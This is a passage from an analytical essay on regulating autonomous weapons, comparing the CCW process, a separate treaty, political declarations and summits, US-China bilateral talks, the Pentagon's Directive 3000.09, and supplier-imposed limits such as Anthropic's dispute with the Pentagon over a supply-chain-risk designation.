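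Rosert objects that an outside treaty would weaken the CCW. She argues that governments gradually change their behaviour when they hear the arguments against a weapon year after year, and that this effect would fade if the treaty's supporters withdrew into a "separate bubble". The evidence from the five years since she wrote is mixed. States that opposed new rules accepted a definition and a paragraph on human control, but Russia still sees no need for restrictions, and the United States has gone from supporting the Assembly's resolutions to opposing them.

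### Whether parallel forums would split the rules

India, South Korea and other governments object that work in several forums would produce competing rules. Russia, which also opposes moving the subject elsewhere, has argued in a working paper that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with defence interests within the consensus framework, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

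A new treaty could define autonomous weapons differently from a CCW protocol. If the treaty dropped the exclusion for a "specific group of targets", the same munition could count as autonomous under the treaty but not under the protocol. A manufacturer selling to states in both agreements would need two legal opinions, and each government would favour whichever definition exempted its own weapons. Small foreign ministries would also have to staff two sets of meetings.

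Different rules do not necessarily conflict, however. If one treaty forbids drones that target people and another permits them within limits, a state that belongs to both can comply with both by not using them. Under Article 2 of the CCW, nothing in the convention detracts from a state's other obligations under the laws of war. Two treaties on anti-personnel mines have coexisted in this way since the 1990s. Negotiators could avoid most problems with definitions by starting from the September 2026 text, which all the CCW's parties have accepted.

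A ban would be harder for countries whose allies had not joined it. A Belgian officer bound by the ban might work in a joint headquarters and help plan an operation in which an American unit wants to use drones that search for infantry. The cluster munitions treaty addresses the same problem by allowing its members to take part in operations with countries that still use the weapons. A similar clause would keep alliances working but weaken the ban somewhat.

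The objection is therefore much stronger against two sets of limits than against one ban. Two treaties with different maximum areas and flight times would confuse commanders, whereas "no machine may target people" means roughly the same thing wherever states adopt it. The objection would also be more persuasive if the single forum were producing rules. Austria told the preparatory meeting that it feared "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", but governments already have that while they wait for consensus.

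### Declarations and summits

Political commitments are quick to make because parliaments do not have to ratify them. In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than fifty countries have endorsed. These countries promise legal reviews, senior oversight of high-risk uses, testing, and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration does not limit targets, area or duration, and China and Russia have not endorsed it. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version that countries endorsed in November 2023 did not.

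The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits, REAIM, on the responsible use of military AI. Both the United States and China supported the statement from the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. The United States signed the Seoul statement in 2024 but China did not, and neither signed the one from A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Because these texts were voluntary and general, the refusals suggest that the two largest military powers have become less willing to make even loose promises with other countries.

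The United States and China may prefer to make commitments to each other. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included that sentence in their accounts of the meeting. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI more broadly in Shenzhen in November 2026, but the record of those talks is much less detailed. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

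The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

Without a text, neither government can show that the other has broken its word. "Involved" is also a weak requirement, which a commander could meet by launching the drone. China's phrase is broader but covers AI in general, and China can decide for itself what "control" means.

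Bilateral talks can still reach the United States and China, whose armies a treaty among willing states would miss. They suit limits, probably narrow ones. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). A useful next step would be a written promise that no machine will fire on the other side's crewed ships or aircraft without a person's approval, with the channel used to report mistakes. Both navies could keep their missile-defence guns under such a promise. It would not protect infantry or lorry drivers in other countries' wars, and a ban on drones that hunt people would be hard to build on an agreement that either president could quickly abandon.

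### Rules that governments and companies set for themselves

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, which covers all the services, sets the most detailed limits any major military power has published. Under the 2023 version, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Before an autonomous weapon enters service, the department must test it in realistic conditions, including against an enemy that adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask its operator. Lawyers must review the weapon, and the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and a third senior official must approve it twice, before formal development and again before fielding.

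Some weapons, such as the Phalanx, do not need the senior officials' approval. The Phalanx is exempt because it defends a crewed ship against incoming objects under an operator's supervision. A munition like the Harpy would need approval, as would a drone that hunts people, and the directive does not forbid the officials from giving it.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need. Urgent need is most likely during a war, when the extra check would be most useful. The rules may also change, since Trump ordered an update in June 2026. A 2023 law requires the department to tell the congressional defence committees about changes to the directive, but Congress would have to pass another law to restore a safeguard the department removed.

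National rules are well suited to limiting autonomous weapons, because a government can match the limits to its own weapons and enforce them through its own chain of command. But other countries have no say in these rules, and an enemy is promised nothing in return for restraint, so it has no reason to hold back. A government can also ban a weapon for itself, but other countries would not be bound by the ban.

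Suppliers can also try to set limits. Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, asked the Pentagon to assure it that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger national security.

Anthropic sued, and in August 2026 a federal court in California held that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law, by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert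 Smith Freehills Kramer, reported in mid-November that the September ruling still stood.

The September ruling creates a problem for any supplier that wants to follow Anthropic's example. The majority accepted the government's argument that the company's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A supplier needs some influence over its product to enforce a restriction, so being better able to enforce one may make it look like a greater threat. A supplier that gives up all control of the model avoids that problem, but can then rely only on the customer's promise to respect the restriction.

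The Pentagon can also buy from a competitor that asks for no assurances. And the software that guides attack drones in Ukraine runs on cheap modules and does not need a large language model such as Claude. A supplier's refusal would matter more for systems that plan operations or coordinate large numbers of drones, where only a few companies make the best models. Such a refusal would work as a ban on one use of one product. A company would find it almost impossible to police limits on area or duration, because it would have to know where the army had sent each drone and for how long.
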